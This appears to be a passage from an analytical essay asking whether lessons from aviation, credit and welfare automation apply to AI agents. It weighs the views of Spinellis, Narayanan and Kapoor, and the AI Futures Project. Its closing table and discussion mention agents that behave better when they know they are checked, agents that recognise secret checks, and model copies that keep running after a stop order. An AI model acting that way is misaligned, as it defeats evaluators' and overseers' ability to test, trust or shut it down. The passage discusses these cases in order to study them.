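Fast updates can introduce faults as well as remove them. The AI Futures Project cites an untested update in 2025, after which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Spinellis writes that when a company uses another firm's model, the model's behaviour may change without notice. This would be like an airline flying an aircraft that had been modified since it was certified.

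### The industries that left good records

Aviation, consumer credit and securities trading are unusual in that all three have powerful regulators and detailed records, and all three survived their failures. Studying such industries can make checks look more reliable than they usually are. Suppose 20 industries automate their work, and their checks hold in eight and fail in 12. If eight of the failures left poor records, historians will study the eight successes and only four failures, and will conclude that checks hold two thirds of the time when the true figure is 40%.

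Including automated decisions about welfare would help correct this bias. Candidates include Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayment of debts that many people did not owe, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's false accusations of unemployment fraud. Darapaneni and colleagues list people excluded by Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, alongside the failures of Knight Capital and the 737 MAX. Tools that predict crime or child maltreatment also belong in the sample. In many of these cases, a government agency ran the system, the people it harmed had little money or influence, and the mistakes were spread over thousands of households, with no single crash to investigate. A history based on them would probably show bad systems running for longer before anyone stopped them.

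This bias weakens the claim that checks generally held, but it strengthens some of the evidence that they failed. If reviewers missed the danger of MCAS in an industry with expert regulators and decades of accident investigation, AI companies with much less outside review have little reason to expect better. But records also cover crashes more than limits that worked, and this opposite bias may be just as large.

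### Ordinary delegation or something new

Spinellis compares using an AI agent with delegating work to an employee or outsourcing it to a supplier. Managers do both routinely, and pilots hand parts of a flight to the autopilot. He thinks much of the resistance to AI agents resembles earlier panics over novels and radio. He also recalls the laws that made a person with a red flag walk ahead of early cars, though he concedes that cars turned out to be dangerous.

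He cares about the task, the controls and who remains accountable. He would give agents work that is bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks, but not final responsibility for safety-critical decisions or irreversible financial transactions. He accepts that agents act much faster than people and are unlikely to object to an absurd instruction, but sees this as a reason for tighter controls.

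Critics doubt that companies will confine agents to such work. The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor inferred slow adoption from the most conservative users, such as hospitals choosing a tool to predict sepsis, but that the most aggressive users will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says their institutions were largely not involved. It agrees that outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against far more capable systems.

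*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar point with chess. Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer, but by about 2013 the person no longer helped. People may therefore supervise AI successfully for some years and then stop being useful. However, chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which most supervised work lacks.

Other critics stress how little anyone knows about AI. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls it "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal and answers that it has risks even its developers can't foresee. This ignorance weakens not only analogies with older systems but also confident predictions of disaster.

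Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that adoption figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In AI as Normal Technology, they cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Other doctors in the survey used AI for tasks such as transcribing notes. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between the release of a feature and its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

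This answer holds up well for medicine, at least for those years, but is weak for AI companies. The AI Futures Project had named AI companies among the adopters that matter most, because they are skilled at using AI and lightly regulated. The worst incidents of 2026 began inside these companies. Spinellis's comparison fits a bank that lets agents make small, reversible payments much better than it fits a company whose agents are building their successors.

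### What would make the comparison more or less convincing

Several observations could help to settle how far the older record applies.

| What to observe | Result that would support the comparison | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes planted in agents' work | Reviewers catch fewer as the agents become more reliable | Reviewers catch as many as before |
| Announced and secret checks on the same agents | Agents make errors at the same rate in both | Agents make fewer errors when they know about the check |
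| Agents moved to a new kind of task | Their record on the old task predicts how they do | It predicts little |
| An order from outside the company to stop a model | Every copy stops | Copies elsewhere keep running |
| A safeguard added after an incident | It limits the damage when a later model fails in a different way | Later models get around it |

Comparing an agent's behaviour under announced and secret checks would be especially informative, because many of the older safeguards depend on the result. But an agent that also recognised the secret checks would look consistent. Apollo Research therefore argues that evaluators need "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

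Narayanan and Kapoor have proposed a way to test their own view. AI as Normal Technology describes plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. If organisations in that field still take years to give agents more authority, that would support the comparison with autopilots and credit scores, while a handover within months would support the critics.
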